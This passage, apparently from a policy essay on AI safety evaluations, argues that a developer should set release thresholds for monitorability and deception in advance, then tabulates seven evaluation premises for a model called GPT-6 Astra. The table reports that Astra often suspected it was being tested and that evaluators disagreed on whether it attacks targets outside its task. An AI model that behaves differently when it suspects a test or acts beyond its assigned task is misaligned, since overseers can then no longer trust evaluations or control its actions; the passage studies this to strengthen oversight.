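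These are good reasons for keeping reviewers, but they don't justify waiting for the results before setting the criteria for a decision. Before testing its next model, OpenAI could state the lowest monitorability it will accept, the largest increase in deception it will tolerate, and which outside findings would delay a release. Reviewers could still refuse a model that met all three conditions. If they released a model that failed any of them, they would have to explain why publicly. Over several releases, outsiders could learn whether the company's judgement deserves trust.

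### The seven premises in current practice

The table applies mainly to OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra, for which there is the most public evidence.

| Premise | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer has defined the property | Partly met | OpenAI describes the dangerous abilities and the main threats, but terms such as "many hardened systems" leave room for disagreement. |
| 2. The measure tracks the property and repeats | Partly met | Two teams got similar virology scores. OpenAI and AISI got very different results on whether Astra attacks targets outside its task. |
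| 3. The search was strong enough | Partly met | Testers used adaptive attacks and several outside teams took part, but Apollo had three days and AISI could not finish its work on monitoring. |
| 4. The sample bounds the rate that matters | Partly met | Replaying 54,218 tasks can measure faults that occur once in 1,600 tasks. It says little about a catastrophe that might occur once in many millions. |
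| 5. Behaviour in the test carries over to use | Unmet | Astra often suspected a test, and Apollo would not treat its low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence. |
| 6. Results for the parts combine | Partly met | OpenAI reviews its protections together, but its main jailbreak results cover the model alone and the full Safeguards Report is internal. |
| 7. The remaining risk is below a limit fixed in advance | Unmet | OpenAI has numerical thresholds for some abilities, but "sufficiently minimize" sets no limit on the risk that remains. |
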